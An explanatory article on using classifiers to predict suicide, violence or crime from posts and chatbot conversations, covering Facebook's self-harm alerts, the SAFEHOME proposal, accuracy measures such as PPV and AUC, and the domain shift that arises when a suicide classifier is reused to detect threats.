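# Predicting violent or criminal behaviour from online activity

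## Self-harm alerts and the proposal to extend them to crime

Predicting violent or criminal behaviour from online activity means using software to scan what people post, search for or type into a chatbot, and flag those who may harm someone. The idea comes largely from suicide prevention. Since 2017 Facebook has used software to find suicidal posts and send them to human reviewers, who can give the writer a helpline number or, in urgent cases, alert the emergency services. Politicians and some scientists have proposed similar systems to predict mass shootings, and at least one large chatbot company already looks for users who seem to be planning violence.

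Facebook users had long been able to report worrying posts. In March 2017, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced a limited American test of software that would find such posts even if nobody had reported them. People had been broadcasting suicides on Facebook Live, the company's live-video service, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought that earlier reports might have prevented some of the deaths, according to *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (Agence France-Presse, 2017). On 27 November, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) announced that Facebook was extending the software to other countries, though not to the European Union, where privacy rules restrict the use of such data. Over the previous month, the software had led to more than 100 "wellness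 checks", visits by police or other first responders to see whether a person is safe. Ten months later, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) put the total above 1,000. These figures do not show how many of the people visited were in danger, or how many lives the visits saved.

The flagging program is a classifier, which assigns a text or a person to a category, usually by computing a score. It learns from examples labelled with the answer it should reproduce. Facebook took its labels from posts that friends had reported and from its reviewers' decisions about them, not from deaths. These labels taught the software, among other things, not to flag people who say their homework makes them want to kill themselves. Facebook holds no medical records, and a spokeswoman said that it seldom learns how a wellness check ended.

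*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, a 2019 law review article by Mason Marks, divides the field in two. "Medical suicide prediction" uses patient records, usually inside a hospital, a health system or an agency such as the US Department of Veterans Affairs, while "social suicide prediction" uses consumer behaviour such as posts, purchases, phone app use and searches. In the United States, medical prediction falls under health privacy law and the rules that protect research subjects, an ethics board has to approve each study, and the results appear in journals. Almost none of this applies to social media companies, which can keep their methods as trade secrets and start using them on the public immediately.

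Marks is mainly concerned with regulation, but his division also affects how well predictions can be checked. A hospital can compare its predictions with the attempts and deaths in its own records. Facebook can compare its predictions only with its reviewers' judgments, so Marks writes that its classifier may merely be predicting what users and moderators "perceive to be suicide risk". A company that wanted to predict assaults would be in a similar position, because it would have the messages but not the crime reports, which the police hold.

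### The argument for extension

The case for extending self-harm alerts to crime is an analogy. Some people who are about to kill themselves say so online, and software can find some of those posts before a friend reports them. Some people who are about to attack others also say so online, and software trained on examples of those posts ought to find some of them too. Reviewers who work around the clock and know how to reach the local police are already in place.

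President Donald Trump asked for something similar on 5 August 2019, after shootings in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, killed 31 people in one weekend. In a speech published by the White House, he directed the Justice Department to work with social media companies on "tools that can detect mass shooters before they strike". His example was the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, where he said there had been many red flags and nobody had acted. This is an odd example, because if people already knew of the red flags, the response failed, and software that produces more flags does not fix that.

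A more detailed plan reached the White House the same month. The Suzanne Wright Foundation, a charity that Trump's friend Bob Wright had founded after his wife died of pancreatic cancer, had been lobbying for a health research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research arm. After the shootings, Ivanka Trump asked supporters of the proposed agency whether it could also help stop mass shootings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House weighs controversial plan on mental illness and mass shootings* (2019). Wright's advisers quickly wrote a three-page plan for a project called SAFEHOME, short for "Stopping Aberrant Fatal Events by Helping Overcome Mental Extremes".

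SAFEHOME would have studied whether phones, smartwatches and similar devices could show that a mentally ill person was about to become violent. The Sun Journal quoted a copy of the proposal, which listed Apple Watches, Fitbits, Amazon Echo, Google Home and brain scans from health-care providers as possible sources of data. The proposal promised "high specificity and sensitivity for early diagnosis of neuropsychiatric violence". Geoffrey Ling, a neurologist and the project's lead scientific adviser, said that every subject would be a volunteer and that the work would take four years and cost $40 million to $60 million. He said that even if the project failed to predict mass shooters, it might find new ways to predict suicide or child abuse.

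Matthew Nock, a suicide researcher at Harvard, liked the idea of the agency but objected to this use of it. He said mental illness is strongly linked to suicide but much more weakly linked to violence against others. In studies of mass shooters, a quarter or fewer had a diagnosed mental illness. This is a serious problem for SAFEHOME, which started with psychiatric patients and looked for changes in their condition. It matters less for a system that scans posts for threats, which can work without information about the writer's diagnosis.

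Marisa Randazzo, former chief research psychologist of the US Secret Service, raised a problem that applies to both designs. She said the technology, even if someone could build it, would probably flag tens or hundreds of thousands more people than there are shooters, and asked how anyone would sort through them. Ling responded to critics by asking what they proposed instead: "The worse you can do is fail, and failing is where we are already." That is reasonable for a study of volunteers, where a wrong prediction stays in a data file. But once an alert can bring armed police to someone's door, a wrong prediction can do more harm than no prediction.

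After a gunman attacked Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, in 2009, the Pentagon set up a task force to study, among other things, the signs that come before "workplace violence, terrorism and suicide" together. The Defense Science Board's *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012), the task force's report, concluded that no effective formula existed for predicting violence "with any degree of accuracy" and titled an appendix "Prediction: Why It Won't Work". The task force recommended threat management instead, in which a trained team looks into a person whose behaviour has worried someone and tries to steer him away from an attack. Software reads text far better now than it did in 2012, but this does not change the appendix's two main reasons, which were that such attacks are rare and that many harmless people show the same warning signs.

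OpenAI has since put the idea into practice with its chatbot. *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy, so alerts about harm to others went further than the self-harm alerts they developed from. OpenAI is under pressure to refer more cases. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, arguing that a single call to the police could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

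### Text, intent and act

The analogy between self-harm alerts and crime alerts conflates three tasks that need different evidence. If a warehouse worker writes to a friend, "I swear I'm going to burn this place down," the tasks are to identify what the message says, judge whether the worker means it, and predict whether there will be a fire.

Testing whether software can detect what a text says requires a large set of messages that competent people have read and labelled. The readers need enough of the surrounding conversation to tell a threat from a joke or a song lyric, and there must be some check that different readers give the same message the same label. Nobody needs to find out what the writer did afterwards. Facebook's software detects what posts say, and the company has been fairly careful not to claim that it does more. An engineer on the project told Card that "we're not trying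 to make a mental health diagnosis", and a note added in 2021 describes the algorithms as a means of identifying content.

Judging present intent requires facts about the person, and most of them are not in the message, such as whether he has a plan, a date or a can of petrol, and what he says when someone asks him. Joseph Franklin, a psychologist who studies suicide risk, said of Facebook's first test that people use the words "kill myself" for many different reasons, and that the text alone does not show which (Scientific American, *Can Facebook's Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?*). A classifier for intent would therefore need labels from interviews, clinical assessments or investigations. Even a visit in person may not settle the question. In an Ohio case that Marks recounts, from before the software existed, police visited a woman after a warning from Facebook.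 She denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officers told her she was going to hospital whether she agreed or not.

Predicting a later act is even harder, because people change their minds, lose their nerve, get help or get caught. Marks cites an American government survey for 2015 in which 9.8 million adults had seriously considered suicide, 2.7 million had made a plan and about 1.4 million had made an attempt. A program that flagged exactly those 9.8 million adults would still be wrong about six times in seven if its users treated each alert as a forecast of an attempt.

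Evidence for this last task has to come from follow-up. Researchers score a group of people, wait for a stated period, and then check death, hospital or arrest records to see who carried out the act. They have to include people the tool did not flag, or they cannot know what it missed. They also need a way to account for alerts that led somebody to step in. If the police visit the warehouse worker and no fire follows, the alert may have prevented one or may have been wrong. Randazzo also asked SAFEHOME's supporters how they would know they were right about something that never happened.

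Both 2019 proposals called for predicting later acts, but the system that made them sound feasible scans posts. Threat management, which the Defense Science Board preferred, is mainly a way of judging intent, and people do most of the work.

### Measuring accuracy

Claims about any of these tools use a few statistics that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 people, and a year later researchers find out which of them had the outcome it was meant to predict.

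| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the outcome in the stated period, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 72 of 90, or 80%. The 18 people in the top row who did not have the outcome are false positives. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, here 8 of 26, or about 31%.

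The tool therefore catches 80% of dangerous people, but it is wrong about more than two-thirds of the people it flags. The overall percentage correct is a worse measure than either of these figures, because the tool classifies 80 of the 100 people correctly, while a tool that never flagged anybody would get 90 right. A police officer with an alert would most want to know the PPV, which can't be worked out from the high sensitivity and specificity SAFEHOME promises because it also depends on the base rate.

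Whoever runs the tool chooses the threshold, which is the score above which the tool flags someone. A lower threshold misses fewer true cases but wrongly flags more people. The Defense Science Board illustrated this with an imaginary test on 10,000 people, ten of them capable of a massacre. With a low threshold, the test finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1,598 others. With a high threshold, the same test finds two of the ten and wrongly flags 39 others.

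When researchers want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. The ten people with the outcome and the ninety without it in the table make 900 such pairs. If the person with the outcome has the higher score in 774 of them, the AUC is 0.86. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing tools but cannot show on its own how many alerts will be false.

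The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will go on to have the outcome. Halving every probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but about 30% of the people given a 15% risk would then have the outcome. The ranking may be enough to decide which case a reviewer should open first, but deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify calling the police requires accurate probabilities.

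All of these measures depend on what counts as the outcome. If "outcome occurred" means that a reviewer thought a post looked suicidal, then 80% sensitivity means that the software flagged 80% of the posts reviewers would have picked. That may be a good result, but it only measures agreement with reviewers. If the outcome data came from death certificates, the same figure would mean that the software had flagged 80% of the people who died by suicide.

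## How self-harm detection works and how well it predicts suicide

*Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues, 2018), a journal article by Facebook staff, describes the company's software, and *Under the hood* (Facebook, 2018), a post by its engineers, gives more technical detail. Facebook has since warned that the post may be out of date, but other systems of this kind follow much the same steps. Researchers or companies collect text, and people label some of it. A program turns the text into numbers and uses them to calculate a score. Reviewers then look at whatever scores above the threshold and decide what to do.

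### Facebook's pipeline

The team first tried a list of words and phrases that experts associate with suicide. This worked poorly because people use the same words in jokes and complaints, so the team instead trained a classifier on reported posts and reviewers' decisions about them.

The hard part was finding useful examples of harmless posts. Almost all Facebook posts are harmless, and a classifier can tell most of them from suicidal posts by looking for words like "die" or "goodbye", but this doesn't help with harmless posts that contain those words. According to Card, the breakthrough came when the team realised it already had a collection of such posts, reported by worried friends and then judged harmless by reviewers.

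The first version of the classifier cut each post into chunks of varying length and compared how often each chunk appeared in suicidal and in harmless posts. It gave a positive weight to chunks that were much more common in suicidal posts and a negative weight to those much more common in harmless ones, then used these weights to score new posts. In "I have so much homework I want to kill myself", "kill myself" would raise the score and "homework" would probably lower it.

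A second classifier scored the comments under the post in the same way. Friends tended to write "Tell me where you are" under posts from people in immediate danger and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combined both scores with the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post was on the writer's own page or a friend's. The engineers later added neural networks that represent words as points in a space, with similar words close together. This helped with languages for which they had few labelled posts. In their best classifier, text accounted for about 80% of the weight and circumstances such as the number of reactions for the rest.

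The engineers wrote that reports and comments from friends and family were still the strongest sign that someone was at risk. The software therefore relies partly on people who have already noticed that something is wrong, and it presumably works less well for people whose posts get no replies. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made a similar point about a study that used friends' Instagram posts to detect depression. She told *Communications of the ACM* that those posts probably reflect support for someone who is already depressed ("Spotting High-Risk Behavior Online").

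A post with a high enough score goes to a reviewer. The engineers wanted to find as many suicidal posts as possible while sending reviewers few false positives. Their write-up omits the threshold, the sensitivity, and the share of flagged posts that reviewers confirmed.

The software also sorts the posts that users report so that reviewers see the most urgent first, which Gomes de Andrade and colleagues call "queue prioritization". Classification errors matter less here, because a person still reads each reported post and a bad score only delays the reading.

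Facebook has not published the criteria reviewers use to decide whether to offer a helpline number or call the emergency services (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022, *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*). It has also withheld details of the software, saying that people could use them to "play games with the system" (WHYY, *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*). The company cites privacy as its reason for not tracking the outcomes of its calls to the police, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019).

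### Where labels come from

Like Facebook, academic researchers have rarely taken their labels from deaths. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, of which 22 dealt with suicide. In 27 of the 75, people such as clinicians, computer scientists or paid online workers judged whether someone showed signs of a condition. Another 25 inferred the condition from the forums people had joined or the accounts they followed, and 17 relied on statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". In 14 studies, volunteers filled in a screening questionnaire. Only two studies started from people who had died by suicide, whose names the researchers found in news reports, and only one used diagnostic codes from medical records. Many studies combined several of these methods, but 33 accepted their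 first set of labels without further checks.

The reasons are mainly practical. Anyone can download public posts and pay people to read them. Recruiting patients requires clinicians, consent forms and ethics approval, and produces dozens of participants, whereas a Twitter search produces thousands. Suicides are rare, and researchers have to match the name of each person who died to an account.

A classifier trained on raters' labels learns to recognise distress that people express. If someone kills themselves without having written anything alarming, raters will have labelled their posts "not suicidal", so the classifier doesn't learn to detect people like them.

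Software can match human raters fairly well in identifying suicidal posts. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2025) trained several classifiers on 8,449 labelled public posts from a social media platform for the military. The best was built on RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned patterns of wording from a large body of general text, so the researchers did not have to design the features themselves. It flagged 85% of the posts that raters had labelled as suicidal (its sensitivity) and left 96% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Raters had labelled 64% of the flagged posts as suicidal, so by their judgement about one alert in three was false. That rate is reasonable if the next step is for a person to read the post.

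*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested how well classifiers trained on easily obtained labels identify real patients with schizophrenia. The researchers built three classifiers from Twitter data. For the first, they labelled all followers of a support organisation's account as having schizophrenia. For the second, they used people who had written that they had the diagnosis, and for the third, only those whose statements psychiatrists had judged to be genuine. For comparison, they trained a fourth classifier on posts from patients with a confirmed diagnosis and from healthy volunteers. They then tested all four on 20 other patients and nine other volunteers.

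| Source of labels | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Following a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Stating a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Stating a diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that performed best on its own data performed worst on the patients, with an AUC of 0.20, which means it usually ranked a healthy volunteer above a patient. The followers of a support organisation include relatives, clinicians and charity workers, so the classifier had learned to find people who talk about mental health. It flagged a volunteer who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was more typical of the Twitter users in its comparison group. The classifier trained on psychiatrists' labels missed a patient who posted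 mainly about travel and hobbies.

The test included only 29 people, so all the figures in the last column are rough. The first three classifiers had also learned from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Such a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later used on is called domain shift. Ernala and colleagues checked that people used words in similar ways on the two sites, but the change of site, rather than the labels, may still have caused some of the drop. The fourth classifier also had an advantage because its training data came from the same clinics as the test data. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a fall from 0.95 to 0.20, though, and no one could have predicted that fall from the scores on Twitter data.

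### Predicting suicidal tweets

The military classifier and Facebook's software are designed to detect distress that people have already expressed. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues, 2020) describes a program meant to identify people earlier. The program, SAIPH (Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic), uses a person's ordinary tweets to predict whether they will later tweet about suicidal thoughts.

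To find cases, the researchers searched Twitter every week from September 2016 to June 2019 for "I suicide thinking OR planning" and downloaded the timelines of the users who came up. A program picked out tweets that matched certain word patterns, and a psychiatrist decided which of them appeared to express suicidal thoughts. The users who had written those tweets were the cases. The researchers left out the phrase "I want to die" because people often use it when they are embarrassed. They found most of the controls by searching for the word "I". Nobody interviewed the users, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that some controls may have had suicidal thoughts without tweeting about them.

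SAIPH scores each tweet for signs of stress, loneliness, hopelessness, insomnia and several other states, and a random forest then combines the scores. Roy and colleagues trained it on 283 cases and 2,655 controls and tested it on a separate group of 277 cases and 2,961 controls, using tweets posted at least a day before the suicidal one. The AUC was 0.88.

Some of this accuracy may reflect earlier suicidal tweets. More than half of the cases in the test had written several. The researchers excluded the week after each one, but they accept that traces may have remained in later tweets. For the 132 people with a single suicidal tweet, the AUC was 0.80, which is probably a better guide to how well SAIPH finds people who have not yet posted one. When the researchers trained the program on data from before August 2018 and tested it on later data, the AUC was 0.83.

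About one person in twelve in the test group was a case. Roy and colleagues note that this is close to the 9.2% of people who had suicidal thoughts in a cross-national survey. But SAIPH predicts suicidal tweets, and the share of Twitter users who will post one in the next week or two is presumably far below 9%. If cases were rarer, the AUC would stay the same but the PPV would fall. At the threshold the researchers considered best, sensitivity was 80% and specificity about 79%. If one user in a thousand were about to post a suicidal tweet, a program with those figures would produce about 260 false alarms for every correct one.

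In a similar calculation, the researchers expected 2.4 false positives for each person correctly flagged as having suicidal thoughts, assuming that 10% of people have them, and about 53 for each person who would attempt suicide. The estimate for attempts is probably optimistic because it assumes that SAIPH would find people who attempt suicide as easily as people who tweet about it, which the study did not test.

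Roy and colleagues also looked for a link between the scores and suicide deaths. In the tweets of nine celebrities who had died by suicide, high scores tended to cluster about 20 days before death, but nine people are too few to establish much. Across 92 American counties, average scores in 2019 were higher where suicide rates were higher. The correlation was weak in August and somewhat stronger in the autumn, but the death rates were from 2017, so the tweets did not forecast them. Scores also changed across the country after the mass shootings of August 2019, which suggests that they partly reflect the public mood.

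### Predicting suicide

Most research on predicting suicide itself has used medical and other official records. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Joseph Franklin and others, combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved. Most of the studies had looked at risk factors, such as depression or a previous attempt, one at a time. The paper recommended machine learning, which can combine hundreds of risk factors.

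*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models that researchers had tested on more than 14 million people in total. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or higher. But for most of them, the positive predictive value (PPV) for death by suicide, which is the share of people flagged as at risk who died by suicide, was 1% or lower.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a large American study, used health records to score visits to mental health specialists by suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths in the next 90 days, so patients in this group were nearly ten times as likely as the average patient to die by suicide. The AUC was 0.86. But only 0.26% of the group died by suicide in that time, because suicide is rare even among people at high risk. Attempts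 were more common, with 5.4% of the group making one.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent review. It includes 53 studies, covering 35 million records, that checked predictions against deaths or hospital treatment for self-harm, and it excludes any that relied on self-reports. Most were cohort studies, which take everyone in a group, such as a hospital's patients, and see who has the outcome. The others were case-control studies, like SAIPH, in which researchers select some people who have had the outcome and some who have not.

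| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The models missed more than half of the people who died by suicide, and about 94% of the people they flagged did not die by suicide. The specificity was high partly because, where a study offered a choice of thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores, which more or less guarantees a specificity of about 95%. A lower threshold would have caught more of the deaths but reduced the PPV further.

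The 6% also comes from groups in which suicide was fairly common, at about 0.7% a year. Spittal and colleagues estimate that models of this quality would have a PPV of about 0.1% in the general population, where they put the suicide rate at 0.01% a year. That estimate is more relevant to a company that scans everyone's posts, although it would use different data.

The models looked much better in case-control studies, with a sensitivity for self-harm of 82%, compared with 46% in cohort studies. Many published positive predictive values (PPVs) are also inflated because researchers often choose equal numbers of cases and controls, then calculate the PPV as if half the population harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues avoided this by using the rates from the cohort studies throughout. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

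Machine learning does not seem to have improved much on the paper questionnaires that came before it. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, by Carter, Milner and colleagues, found a pooled PPV for suicide of 5.5% for these older scales. The two reviews cover different patients and periods, so they are only loosely comparable, but Spittal and colleagues also concluded that the new models were no better than the old scales.

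The studies in this review date from 2025 or earlier, and most used simpler methods than today's language models. At least two used transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. One predicted suicide among American veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients, with a sensitivity of 45% and a PPV of 1.6% over 180 days. The other identified which of 778 Spanish psychiatric patients had harmed themselves from their notes, with a sensitivity of 91% and a PPV of 87%. But it was a case-control study, and 18% of the patients were cases. If only 0.1% had been cases, as in the veterans study, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 3%.

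Language models have improved greatly since then, and a 2026 model will probably understand a post or a doctor's note better than either of these did. It could still predict suicide poorly if the text contains little information about what the person will do in three months, which he may not know himself. Posts might include information that medical records lack, such as how someone feels tonight. Only a follow-up study that checks posts against death records could show whether posts improve prediction.

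Other researchers are more hopeful about prediction in hospitals and clinics. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models, including ones that used conventional statistics. Only 14 had been tested on new data from elsewhere, but five of these performed well, and two of the five were also adequately calibrated. The reviewers rated nearly all the studies as at high risk of bias, so the review supports only a few models.

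Seyedsalehi and colleagues cite the argument that mental health services have to decide who gets scarce treatment, and that clinicians now do this by judgment alone. Spittal and colleagues reply that if a service reserves intensive care for the top 5%, it will miss most of the people who later die, and many of the patients it treats, perhaps most, may not need that care. If a clinic has ten places and a hundred patients, a reasonably good ranking is still better than choosing at random. This supports using scores to allocate help, but not treating a high score as a finding that a particular person will attempt suicide. *Suicide prediction models* (2020) considered the complaint that low PPVs make these tools worthless, and called the existing ones "suboptimal".

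### Helping people who are in distress now

There is a good argument that systems like Facebook's only need to detect distress, not predict deaths. A man who writes that he wants to die is in distress when he writes it, and a friend who saw the message would ask whether he was all right without first estimating his chance of suicide in the next 90 days. An alert about a man in distress is correct even if he would never have attempted suicide, because he could use help. By this standard, the only false positives are people who were joking, quoting a song or complaining about homework.

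Clinical advice has moved in a similar direction. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals stop sorting self-harm patients by predicted risk and instead assess each patient's needs, treat treatable problems and provide aftercare. This advice applies to people who have already come to hospital, so it does not show that a company should search for people who self-harm.

The ethicists Halsband and Heinrichs examine whether it should. In their example, Alice is crossing a bridge and sees a man standing outside the railing. She has a duty to talk to him, although she cannot be certain that he will jump. They take the conditions for such a duty from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Someone must be at risk of serious harm, the helper's action must be necessary and likely to prevent the harm, and the burden on the helper must not be too great compared with the good the action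 does.

Unlike Alice, Facebook has to build and pay for a system before it can see anyone on the bridge. Halsband and Heinrichs compare Facebook to a maintenance company whose cameras happen to show people climbing over railings. They conclude that Facebook has no duty of this kind and deserves no moral credit for its programme, but that private companies can play an important role if they follow rules that protect users' autonomy.

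The defence requires that help be likely to work, but Scientific American reported that there was little evidence that resources such as suicide hotlines save lives. Moreno, a researcher, told the magazine that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report again. Marks, the law professor, told WHYY that users who fear a visit from the police may stop talking openly about suicide. If so, the software would have fewer of the posts it depends on.

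The harm a mistaken prediction does depends on the response. Roy and colleagues suggest showing people information about suicide prevention online, and speculate that those who don't need it will ignore it as they do irrelevant advertisements. That seems right for a helpline number, but the experts in the New York Times report warned that police visits could provoke a suicide, force people who were not suicidal into psychiatric evaluations, or end in arrests or shootings.

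A contributor to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* who used to work for the Cornell police replies that friends, neighbours and room-mates already call the police when they are worried, and that they too sometimes call when there is no danger or fail to call when there is. The contributor knew of no visit that had escalated dangerously and was confident that some had saved lives. This is a fair point about any single visit, but software can scan millions of people whom nobody was worried about, so it could lead to many more visits, a larger share of them unnecessary. To justify sending the police, a company needs evidence that the person is in immediate danger, not just distressed.

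The defence is also harder to apply to crime. Halsband and Heinrichs treat crime prevention separately from suicide prevention because only the state may legitimately use force, so the question for a company is how far the authorities can make it cooperate. A man who writes about killing his manager may be in distress and might welcome an offer of help, as might a man who writes about killing himself. But the alert about the threat to the manager is supposed to protect her, and showing the man a helpline number may not do that.

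## Using a self-harm classifier to find violent posts

To protect the manager, the software would first have to detect the message about her. A company that has a classifier for suicidal posts might hope to reuse it for threats, unchanged or after a little retraining. The software would only have to recognise a second kind of alarming text, which should be much easier than predicting a murder.

No published study seems to have trained a classifier on suicidal text and then tested it on threats against other people. But researchers have tested both mental health and violence classifiers on platforms the classifiers weren't trained on, so there is some evidence about what to expect.

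How a suicide classifier handles violent posts depends largely on what it learned in training. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and half from r/teenagers, where teenagers chat. Only the r/SuicideWatch posts count as suicidal. A classifier can do well on this data by learning how a support forum differs from teenage small talk. A threat to burn down a warehouse doesn't belong in either forum, and the training data doesn't show the classifier how to label it.

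Classifiers score very high on this kind of data. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, report F1 scores of about 93% to 99% on four sets of Reddit posts, including one for detecting suicidal thoughts. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV, and is high only if both are high. These scores show how well a classifier handles new posts of the kind it was trained on.

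### What changes between suicidal posts and threats

Domain shift is a mismatch between training data and later data, and it can involve any of three probabilities. For a text x with label y ("yes" or "no"), P(x) is how often each text appears, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y given x) is the chance that a particular text should be labelled "yes". A classifier learns to estimate P(y given x) from its training examples.

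Moving to threats changes P(x), the distribution of the text. Visitors to a suicide forum often write sentences like "I can't go on" and presumably seldom write "they will pay". A classifier that weights phrases by how often they appear in suicidal posts has little basis for scoring the second sentence. It will make more mistakes on unfamiliar text even if the correct answer for each sentence stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and the usual remedy is to train on some text from the new setting.

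P(y), the proportion of posts that should be labelled "yes", changes because threats and suicidal posts are not equally common, and both are much rarer on a real platform than in a training set. Suppose that "I can't go on" is ten times as common in suicidal posts as in other posts, and that "they will pay" is ten times as common in threats as in other posts. In a training set where half the posts are suicidal, a post containing "I can't go on" has about a 91% chance of being suicidal. The chance is the same for "they will pay" in a training set where half the posts are threats. If one post in 100 on the platform is suicidal, the chance for "I can't go on" falls to about 9%. If one post in 1,000 is a threat, the chance for "they will pay" falls to about 1%.

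This is label shift. It also changes P(y given x), but predictably, so anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities with the same arithmetic.

The most serious problem with this plan is that the correct label for a given sentence changes. A suicide classifier should flag "I can't go on" but not "they will pay", while a threat classifier should do the opposite. This change in P(y given x), the probability of a label given the text, is called concept shift. Training on more unlabelled posts won't fix it, because the wording of the posts hasn't changed, only their correct labels. The program needs new labels, or at least a description of the new task.

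A suicide classifier would still catch some threats by accident. "I'm going to kill him tonight" shares five of its six words with "I'm going to kill myself tonight", so a program that counts words might well flag both. Some posts are both suicidal and threatening, such as "I can't go on, and they will pay for what they did", and classifiers for suicide and violence should both flag them. But a company could hardly rely on a suicide classifier to find threats, since many threats contain no words associated with suicide.

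Facebook's second classifier, which scored the comments under a post, would have a similar problem. "I'm here for you" is comforting under a suicidal post, but it could be an offer to help with revenge if the post is about getting even with someone.

### Mental health classifiers on new platforms

Mental health classifiers often do badly on data unlike their training data, even when they are still predicting the same thing. The Twitter classifiers that Ernala and colleagues tested on real patients are one example. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on one social media platform, tested them on another, and found a "substantial loss" in performance. They also found several confounding factors (incidental differences between the groups being compared) that can make a classifier look better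 than it is.

The loss can occur even within a single platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) trained depression classifiers on one set of Reddit posts and tested them on other, very similar sets. Different researchers had assembled the sets in different ways, and classifiers free to use any pattern in the text learned shortcuts that worked only on the set they were trained on. Classifiers that had to look for the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire, such as fatigue or low self-esteem, generalized better to the other sets. Making a classifier look for specific features of threats, such as a target, a weapon or a time, might help in a similar way, but this would require a new classifier rather than a reused one.

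Pall and Yadav (2026) provide the most detailed recent figures in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They trained four language models of about RoBERTa's size on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. They excluded one model's Reddit result because the model had already been trained on the same Reddit data. For the other three, the AUC fell from at least 0.98 on the original data to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter, which is not far above guessing.

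The models' confidence also stayed high when they were wrong. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged about 6 percentage points on the original data and about 50 on Twitter. Pall and Yadav could remove most of this gap by lowering the models' confidence, but this barely changed the AUC. They also compared the ten words that most influenced the models' decisions on the original data with the ten on the new platform, and the two lists usually had no words in common.

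Part of the drop comes from the labels. The Reddit and Twitter data came with emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions by treating sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. An angry post about a referee would therefore be labelled as stress. The training posts were also much longer, averaging 118 words compared with 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The drop is therefore probably larger than a change of platform alone would cause. It may be closer to what would happen if a company used a suicide classifier to find threats, because both the text and the meaning of the labels would change in that case too.

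Pall and Yadav trained the models a little longer on a tenth of the posts from each new platform (625 from Reddit and 286 from Twitter). This raised the AUC on the remaining posts by an average of 0.216, enough to take a score of 0.64 to about 0.86. So a few hundred labelled examples can recover much of the lost performance, at least when every category has plenty of examples.

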